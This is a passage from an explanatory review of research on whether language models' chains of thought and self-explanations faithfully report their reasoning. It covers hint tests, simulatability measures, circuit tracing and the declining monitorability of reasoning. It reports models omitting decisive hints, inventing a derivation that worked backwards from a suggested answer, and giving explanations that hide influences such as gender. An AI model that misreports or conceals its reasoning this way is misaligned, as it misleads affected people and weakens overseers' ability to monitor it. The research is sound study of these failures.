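According to the judge, models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. The phrase search gives different results because it counts any reference to what a professor believes, even if the chain then presents the answer as worked out independently. The judge counts only chains that give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Most of the chains apparently mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the opinion as a reason.

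Scores for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Chen and colleagues' study, 59% in Chua and Evans (2025) and 74.8% in Young's. Chua and Evans also measured 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. Young suggests that DeepSeek-R1 scored higher in the newer study because the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. The 39% score therefore isn't a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1, though even in Young's study the model left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it switched its answer.

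People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young takes the gap to suggest that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The count can't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of a long chain of thought anyway. Either way, a rejected applicant who receives only the answer can't see what was left out.

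### A calculation that ran backwards

The hint test can show that a model left something out, but not how the model arrived at its answer. Lindsey and colleagues were able to check this in one case, where they gave Claude a trigonometry problem that involved multiplying a cosine by 5 and added a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation in several steps, in which the cosine came to 0.8 and the result to 4.

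In the written reasoning, Claude appears to calculate the cosine and then use it to get the answer. The researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that Claude had started from the suggested 4 and worked out that the cosine would have to be 4/5, or 0.8. It then presented 0.8 as something it had calculated.

Claude failed to mention the hint and also gave a false account of where the number 0.8 came from. A reader who didn't know about the hint would misunderstand the calculation, and adding a sentence about the hint at the end would not correct that.

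### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues conclude from such cases that a chain of thought, on its own, does not explain a model's output. Following Fleisher, they accept an idealised account that doesn't describe every internal calculation, provided that it gets the important causes right. They set out four conditions, which one of their examples can illustrate. A model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 13, adds up the sides and answers 30.

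- Causal relevance: each written step matters to the answer. If researchers replace a step with its negation and the model still answers 30, that step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the written reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies it without mentioning where it came from. The steps about the triangle are then not the real basis for its answer.
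- Completeness: the text discloses all the critical causes. Silence about a decisive hint violates this condition.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards that apply to it, such as the rules of logic or the law.

Sometimes a violation is visible in the text. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in one step and later used the right value without comment. In the triangle example, a model might calculate the third side as 16 and then add up 5, 12 and 13. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have done some of the work outside those steps.

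Testing whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer requires changing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, then checked whether the answer changed. How often it did varied considerably between tasks.

Such results are hard to interpret whether or not the answer changes. If researchers delete "12 × 12 = 144" from a derivation of the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12 because it has memorised the fact. The deleted step could still have contributed to the original answer, with the model relying on memory only after the deletion. If the answer does change, the missing step may not be the cause, because the model may instead be reacting to edited text that is unlike anything it would write.

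The soundness condition creates a problem for the definition. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement" for faithfulness, because a model can reason incorrectly. A paragraph later, they call the four conditions "jointly necessary". If all four are necessary, no chain of thought can faithfully describe bad reasoning.

Suppose the hiring model writes, "The applicant mentions a disability, so I will reject her," and this reasoning did decide the case. The reasoning is illegal in many countries, and Barez and colleagues count compliance with legal constraints as part of soundness. Under the strict reading, the text would be unfaithful because the reasoning it accurately reports is discriminatory, even though it would tell the applicant exactly what she wanted to know.

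Their paper contains a better definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to guide the decision. An explanation can meet this definition even if the decision was bad and the reasoning behind it unsound. Soundness is better understood as a requirement for justifying a decision, and for another of their aims, which is reasoning that people can learn from or rely on.

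### How often researchers rely on written reasoning

To find out whether the problem matters in practice, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from each by the role that written reasoning played in its claims. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. Most of these papers used the chain of thought as part of a method, such as reading it to diagnose a model's errors. The rest, 3.1% of all the papers, relied on it for safety. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but did not rely on it for anything else.

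The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in work on autonomous robots, at 14 of 37. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too small a sample to distinguish from the overall figure. The survey did not measure how often the researchers' assumption is false. A paper that relies on chains of thought for hard planning problems may be better justified than one that relies on them for easy questions, which the model could have answered without writing out any reasoning.

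One objection is that this standard is too high, since people also rationalise their decisions. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields we can check people's accounts against other evidence, such as official documents. They add that training can teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's brain.

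### Is silence a false explanation or an incomplete one?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave the most detailed reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which responds to an earlier version of the position paper. They argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves many processes running at once, and a chain of thought has to compress them into a single sequence of text, so it always leaves something out. If a model considered both the chemistry and the professor's opinion but wrote only about the chemistry, its text could be accurate but incomplete.

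They also object that the test's designers decide in advance which cause a model must mention. A model can fail for omitting the hint even if it describes its main reasons accurately, or pass by mentioning a hint that hardly affected it. In their view, the test measures whether a model reports one known influence, which is useful to know but isn't the same as faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the earlier results. They gave three small models questions with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag containing the answer, or black squares marking the answer. The squares also marked the correct options in solved examples earlier in the prompt. When a model switched its answer after seeing a hint, its chain of thought failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of cases. For metadata and black squares, the figure was close to 100%.

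They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed:

- The filler test, which comes from Lanham and colleagues, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain counts as faithful. More than 20% of the failed chains passed in many of the settings, and up to 60% did for one Llama model with the black squares.
- The unlearning test trains the model to forget a single reasoning step and then asks for an answer without a chain of thought. If forgetting any one of the steps changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful. For the same Llama model, at least half of the chains that could be tested passed, whatever the hint.

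The tests also gave conflicting results. Google's Gemma model did relatively well on the filler test and badly on the unlearning test, partly because the tests apply to different cases. The unlearning test can be used only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought. Those are largely the cases in which replacing the chain with dots would not change the answer.

These results support the claim that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it omits the hint, but they do not establish that it accurately explains the answer. If a model reaches the professor's answer through a bad argument about chemistry, replacing that argument with dots may well change the answer. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the filler test measures causal dependence and the hint test measures completeness, so a chain of thought can pass one and fail the other.

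### What more samples can show

Zaman and Srivastava tried to distinguish incomplete accounts from unfaithful ones by having the model answer repeatedly. If the hint is part of the model's reasoning but is often lost when that reasoning is compressed, some attempts should mention it. More attempts should not produce a mention of the hint if the account is unfaithful.

For each question, they generated 128 chains of thought and kept the n chains that led to the suggested answer. Let c be the number of these that acknowledge the hint. The probability that at least one of k randomly chosen chains acknowledges it is

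faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all the questions. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chains leave out the hint.

Suppose that 10 chains led to the suggested answer and 2 of them acknowledge the hint. If we draw one chain at random, the chance that it acknowledges the hint is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. If we draw four, there are 210 possible selections, 70 of which contain no chain that acknowledges the hint, so the chance of drawing at least one that does is 1 − 70/210, or about 67%.

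With the professor's hint, Gemma reached nearly 90% at 16 chains, while the two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, sampling more chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor is incompleteness. They suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, unlike a tag or a mark on the page. In a later experiment with larger models, Qwen-3-32B was an exception. Its results rose for all three hints, though most for the professor's.

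The curves are weaker evidence for the argument than they appear, because faithful@k rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of acknowledging the professor, the probability of at least one acknowledgement in 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. If the chance for a metadata tag were 0.1% per chain, the same probability would be under 2%. Different base rates could therefore produce both the steep curve and the flat one, even if the model were faithful only some of the time.

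Zaman and Srivastava discuss this possibility and concede that faithful@k can't settle it for an individual question. They think the large difference between the hints counts against it, because random faithfulness should produce similar growth for all of them. But with a near-zero base rate, growth would also look flat over 16 attempts.

Errors by the model that judged whether a chain acknowledged the hint also weaken the measurements. Only 36% of the chains it marked as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. The filler and unlearning results still held when the researchers excluded every chain that contained words from the hint. That check does not cover faithful@k, which depends directly on the judge's count.

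For someone affected by a decision, the relevant number is usually faithful@1. The applicant receives an account of the run that rejected her, so it doesn't help her that the model would have mentioned her disability in one of the next 15 runs.

### How a hint can work through the text

Another claim in the dispute is that the model writes its chain of thought merely to rationalise an answer that the hint has already settled. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. A hint might change the answer directly, and it might also change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer.

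Let x be the original prompt and c the chain of thought it produces. Let x_h be the prompt with the hint and c_h the chain it produces, and let p be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer. Then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c),

each averaged over the questions. To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the old chain of thought. To measure the indirect effect, they remove the hint but insert the chain that the model wrote when it had seen the hint.

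Suppose the model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time with neither the hint nor the altered chain. If adding only the hint raises this to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If inserting only the altered chain raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

For the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata tag, which simply states the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. With the metadata tag, however, the larger Qwen model's altered chains made the suggested answer less likely.

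This is good evidence that the text is not always an afterthought, but much weaker evidence that it explains the answer. Suppose the sentence about the applicant's disability leads the hiring model to write at length about her missing years of experience, and that text leads it to reject her. The chain of thought would have caused the rejection, and the indirect effect would be large. But the applicant would read that she lacked experience and would not learn that the model wrote about it at length because of her disability.

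Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this warning in the 2026 version of the position paper, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two groups are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both want researchers to test written reasoning with interventions before relying on it. They differ mainly over what to call a text that is accurate but omits a decisive factor. "Incomplete" may be a fair description for a researcher studying how models solve problems, but an applicant who asks why she was rejected is asking for the omitted factor.

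### Defining faithfulness by the flow of information

A test based on hints works only for influences that someone thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a definition that doesn't depend on any particular hint. They call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, information that matters to the answer goes from P to C and from C to A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from P straight to A. They require three properties:

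- Sufficiency: the chain of thought determines the answer. Formally, H(A | C) is low, where H measures how uncertain someone is about the answer after seeing only the chain.
- Completeness: someone who has the chain learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Formally, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the amount of additional information.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer.

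None of these three properties implies the others. A chain that reads "so the answer must be D" is sufficient, but it is unnecessary if the model would have chosen D from the prompt alone. An account of bad reasoning can still be faithful, because none of the properties requires the reasoning to be sound.

For Jia and colleagues, completeness requires the information to pass through the text, whereas Barez and colleagues require the text to disclose the critical causes. In the case where the applicant's disability made the model write about her experience, the chain of thought could satisfy all three properties without mentioning the disability. The chain would determine the rejection, the rejection would depend on it, and the prompt would add no further information about the decision. The definition identifies hints that bypass the chain of thought, but it can miss those that influence its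 content without being mentioned.

Jia and colleagues used several methods to measure the properties. One gives the chain to a separate model and measures how uncertain that model remains about the answer. Another calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the representation of each token, then compares the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the chain's. A third blocks the model's access to the chain when it answers and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers change.

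They checked these measurements on two models that had switched their answers because of hints. Other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 54.3% of the time. The uncertainty and sensitivity measurements also ranked Qwen as more faithful. Blocking access to the chain gave the opposite ranking, because Qwen's answers shifted less. So even a direct test of whether a model needs its chain can rank models incorrectly if acknowledging hints is the right standard, which Zaman and Srivastava would dispute.

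The definition also suggests a different way to train models. Jia and colleagues changed training so that it no longer strengthened the direct connection from prompt to answer. In tasks where the models could exploit a hint or cheat on a programming test, this made the shortcuts more visible in their chains of thought.

### Models that need to write less

All of these tests rely on a model writing down at least some of the reasoning behind its answers. Late in 2026, two groups reported that models are increasingly able to answer without doing so. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after pre-training can solve more problems without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Developers pursue better prediction because it makes models generally more capable, so the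 trend is likely to continue even if nobody intends it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, observed a similar trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out the steps.

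Barez and colleagues discuss one of the best arguments for trusting written reasoning. On sufficiently hard problems, the argument goes, a model has to write out intermediate results, so the text must be part of the computation that produces the answer. This is plausible for problems that a model can't solve any other way, but the argument applies to fewer problems as models learn to do more without writing.

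## Judging an explanation by how well it predicts the model's answers

The hint test is informative only when the hint changes the model's answer, and hints change the strongest models' answers less and less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. The paper defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on similar inputs.

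If the hiring model's explanation for rejecting the applicant mentions only her two years of experience, a reader would expect the model to reject her even without the sentence about her disability. If the model then accepts her, the reader's prediction was wrong, which counts against the explanation.

Under this definition, faithfulness depends on the model's outputs rather than on the process inside it. Outputs are far easier to observe, so this makes faithfulness measurable, but the test may measure something other than faithfulness.

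### Predictions with and without an explanation

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal worked out much of the method in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using classifiers that judged film reviews and people's incomes. They asked 32 students to predict the classifiers' outputs without explanations and then with them, and measured the change in accuracy. They balanced right and wrong outputs so that students couldn't succeed just by knowing the correct answer. Few of the five explanation methods they tested clearly helped. LIME raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data, but no method had a clear effect on the film reviews.

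In one version of the task, students saw an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an altered input. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied it to explanations that language models write in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader trying to predict GPT-4's answers.

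Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of readers' predictions that were right, counting only questions that the explanation settles. Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions. It had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

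The 80% is hard to interpret, because readers might have predicted almost as well with no explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to comparing predictions made with and without explanations. Both people and model judges predicted better with the explanations. The weaker of two model judges gained about 30 percentage points on average. The stronger gained about 15, since it already predicted fairly well without them.

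### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues carried out the largest of these experiments. Six of their seven datasets consist of records about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The model had to predict whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether a breast cancer will return, whether an employee will soon leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and proceeded as follows:

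1. The model under study answers the first question in a pair and explains its answer. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.
2. A separate predictor model sees that question, the answer and the second question, and predicts how the model under study will answer the second one.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation added.
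4. The model under study answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Five predictor models did this for each model under study, and the researchers averaged the results.

In the six datasets of records, the two questions in a pair describe real records that differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. When the researchers tried an earlier method that edits one feature at a time, it produced an impossible patient, a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. People learn little from a model's answer about such a patient.

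Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.30. The explanations have removed a net 30% of the predictors' errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the predictors did worse with the explanations. Dividing by the possible gain matters because the same gain of 0.09 from a starting accuracy of 0.90 would remove 90% of the errors, giving an NSG of 0.90.

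Explanations from all 18 models helped predict the models' answers. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. The accuracy of predictions about GPT-5.2 rose from 72.5% to about 82%, an NSG of 35%. Larger Qwen models wrote more informative explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. The Qwen models' explanations for users were also more useful than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. Only the instructions for the explanations asked the models to discuss what had influenced their decisions.

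Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes of answer. Without explanations, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the explanations cut this to 18%. Any text that argues for the first answer might make a predictor more inclined to expect that answer again. The two strongest predictors wrongly expected a change less often and gained only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

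NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the driving dilemmas. All the Gemma models had negative scores on the dilemmas, meaning the predictors were less accurate with those models' explanations than without them.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

The share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading. These figures slightly overstate how often explanations mislead, since they include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

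Part of the gap between the explanations' score and a perfect score arises because the model under study is inconsistent. The researchers ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that someone who always predicted its most common answer to each question would reach an NSG of 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the gap.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. It can continue into a concrete barrier, which will kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and the women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and wrote that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into an occupied crossing. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men in the crossing. GPT-5.2 should have continued again under its stated principle, but it chose to swerve. Claude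 Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle against taking active measures to harm people.

Each model answered each version only once, so we can't conclude from this pair of questions that either model generally prefers to spare women. But even if chance played a part, the principle did not reliably determine the answer, and a reader who believed the explanation would have thought it did. Gender was an ordinary part of the question rather than a planted hint.

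In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive manager earned more than $50,000. It called her occupation the dominant factor. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, though comparing the two women doesn't show which of those factors changed the prediction.

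Mayne and colleagues found little sign across the income data that models conceal their use of sensitive characteristics, although such cases suggest it. Explanations were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed between the two questions, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. The results were less reassuring on questions about social stereotypes, where the two models they tested had an NSG of only 9% and 3%, close to the low score on the dilemmas.

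### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

A model's explanation might help because the model, when interpreting itself, may be able to use internal variables and intermediate calculations that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this the privileged access hypothesis.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined recently, while Claude stressed her low salary and junior position. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors correctly predicted whether a model would change its answer when they had read that model's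 own explanation, but got it wrong when they had read the other model's.

On average, the difference was much smaller:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But the other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths as much benefit, so most of what the predictors learned apparently came from what any competent model would write in defence of the same answer.

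The remaining tenth has several possible causes. Most of the models write a hidden chain of thought and could have repeated parts of it in their explanations. This can't explain the advantage of the Gemma models, which write no hidden chain of thought, though their advantage was also the smallest. In some prompts the model explained before it answered, so its answer could depend on its own explanation but not on an outsider's. A model could also have learned in training to treat tenure as important, and so both write about tenure and decide by it without observing anything inside itself.

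The outsiders were also at a disadvantage, because they had explained their own answers and had not been asked to study the other model. A fairer comparison would use an outsider that had learned how that model behaves.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) set up such a contest. They first built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to discover the cause. In one case, Gemma misdescribed the range of a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

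Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on data about itself and a Llama model on the same data about Qwen, then swapped the models' roles. If a model had privileged access to its own workings, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but in both cases the other model did equally well.

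By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internals did so more accurately than other models trained for the same job, including more capable ones. This advantage appeared even with the two models Karvonen and colleagues used, on the narrower question of whether a hint had changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more training data before it appears in a broader task. The 2025 paper also found that models were better at explaining other models that were more similar to them, so a model's advantage in explaining itself may come partly from being identical to the model it explains.

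Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn against treating success in such tests as introspection. In an earlier study, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well, so the models could have done so without using their internal states. They add that even privileged access to those states would not be enough for introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold. Its reports would depend on an internal state and could be highly accurate, but the program would have no representation of itself.

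The rejected applicant has less reason than researchers to care whether models have privileged access. If another model could explain the decision equally well after studying the hiring model's behaviour, she would lose nothing by relying on that explanation. She might prefer one that didn't come from the company.

### Training models to explain themselves

If researchers can measure how much an explanation helps a predictor, they can also reward a model for writing more helpful ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with chains of thought. They gave a model a question with a hint, then had a second model read its reasoning and predict what it would answer without the hint. They rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. The model therefore had to mention a hint that had changed its answer and avoid attributing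 its answer to one that hadn't. It could still follow a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, as long as its reasoning showed this.

The training improved detection of the hints' influence by 35 percentage points. For more general changes to the question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, prediction improved by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. The models had learned to report a particular kind of influence much better than influences in general.

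Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried smaller changes. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model decides that he wants to be helpful. If he "secretly" stays late, the model may decide that he wants to take the credit. The researchers rewarded explanations that mention the added word if, and only if, it changed the answer. To score a model, they calculated

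Corr(I, M),

where I is 1 if the addition changed the decision and 0 if it did not, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the addition and 0 if it does not. A model that always mentions the addition, or never does, scores zero. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a set of questions that the model had not trained on. Training with random words did little to help models report the influence of a user's opinion.

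Cheah and colleagues also trained models only to state, yes or no, whether an addition had changed their answer. These models became about as good at detecting the influence, but they still left it out when asked to explain their decisions. The successful training also has a limit, because an explanation can earn the reward by mentioning "secretly" without correctly saying how the word affected the decision.

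Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and many of these were false. Strong predictors were already more accurate, so believing false claims harmed their predictions more.

All such training changes the model that the explanations are meant to describe. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their data record how the original model behaved, while the trained model may behave differently. Explanations could also become more accurate because the model starts to act as it says it does. A company might welcome that, but it would not help anyone understand a decision the model made before the training.

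### When one model's reasoning leads others to the same answer

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether one model's chain of thought would lead other models to the same answer. A separate model removed any explicit statement of the answer, and the other models then received the reasoning as if it were their own. On 100 medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised agreement among five models from 25% to 66%.

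The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning and 24% with the reasoning of a much smaller model. When Pal and colleagues trained another small model on the task, agreement among the models that received its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

This property is useful for teaching or for passing on a scientific idea, if the reasoning is right, but it is a poor guide to why the first model gave its answer. Suppose the hiring model writes that the advertisement asks for five years' experience and the applicant has two. Given this text, most other models would probably reject her as well, even if the first model had rejected her because of her disability. In a small survey, people also preferred the reasoning that produced more agreement, so the explanations that best lead other models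 to the same answer may also be the ones that people trust.

### Good predictions from a wrong description

Normalized simulatability gain comes closer to the reasons for a decision, because it measures predictions about the model that wrote the explanation. But an explanation, like a surrogate model, can support perfect predictions and still be false. Suppose a model decides whether numbers are even by looking at the last digit, but its explanation describes dividing each number by two and checking for a remainder. Both procedures give the same answer for every whole number, so no set of test questions could reveal that the explanation describes the wrong procedure.

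A false explanation can also pass if the test is too narrow. If the company checks the hiring model's explanations on pairs of applications that differ only in experience and education, "she had too little experience" may predict every answer. The disability will affect the explanation's score only if some pairs differ in whether they mention a disability.

The opposite failure happens when an explanation is true but its reader can't use it. A printout of the model's weights is the extreme case, but a short explanation in plain words can fail too. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model truthfully explains that it thinks omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader will expect it to say that pigs can. But if the model doesn't believe that pigs are omnivores, it will say no, and the reader's prediction will be wrong because the explanation left out what the model believes about pigs.

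An explanation that truthfully reports a random choice is just as hard to score. In a dilemma where five people would die either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was correct but didn't help the predictors anticipate the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't judge such cases without running the model many times.

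Longer outputs need a looser standard than exact prediction. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording. The explanation is still useful because it narrows down what the model might write.

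Defenders of the predictive definition can accept most of this. Nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly to compare them with its explanation, so every test has to rely on some consequence of those reasons. Mayne and colleagues compare a self-explanation to the surrogate models that methods such as LIME produce, which researchers also judge by how well they predict the original model on similar inputs. They argue that people mainly want explanations to understand how a model behaves around a given case. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly not as an account of the model's internal computation. Judging explanations by prediction also lets researchers compare very different kinds on one scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this with models' own rationales and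 verbal descriptions of input-feature scores.

This is a good answer for the applicant, whose question is about behaviour: would the model have accepted her without the sentence about her disability? She can't run the model herself, so an explanation that lets her predict its answers is useful to her. It is a weaker answer for an engineer who plans to change the model. An engineer who believes that the model divides by two will look for the wrong mechanism, and will have no reason to expect the ways further training could break the last-digit rule it actually uses.

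Even for the applicant, a good average score doesn't guarantee that the explanation in her own case is a good guide to the model's answers. GPT-5.2's explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors, but in 7.7% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading them. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open whether the explanations would be as informative if a model did have one.

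## How Claude added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

An engineer who needs to know which procedure a model used has to look at its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case, they traced the steps Claude took to add 36 and 59. Claude gave the correct answer and then explained how it got it, so the researchers could compare its explanation with those steps.

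### Building a graph of the computation

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes the information at each position. Many of the MLP's neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a reader would learn very little from a list of the active ones.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs. They call its units features. (A feature in this sense is a unit inside the substitute, not a property of the input such as an applicant's experience.) The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them. Each one reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

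(sum over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖²) + λ × (penalty for active features),

where y is the output of an original MLP, ŷ is the substitute's imitation of it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term makes the imitation accurate. The second keeps most features at zero, so that only about a hundred are active at each position. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read passages of text that activate it.

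Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rough surrogate for the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded tokens that were easy to predict. The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply the remaining difference between the original MLP outputs and the imitation. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much information flows from each position to each other position, fixed at the original model's values. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though this is partly because the error nodes supply everything the features missed.

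With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is simple to calculate:

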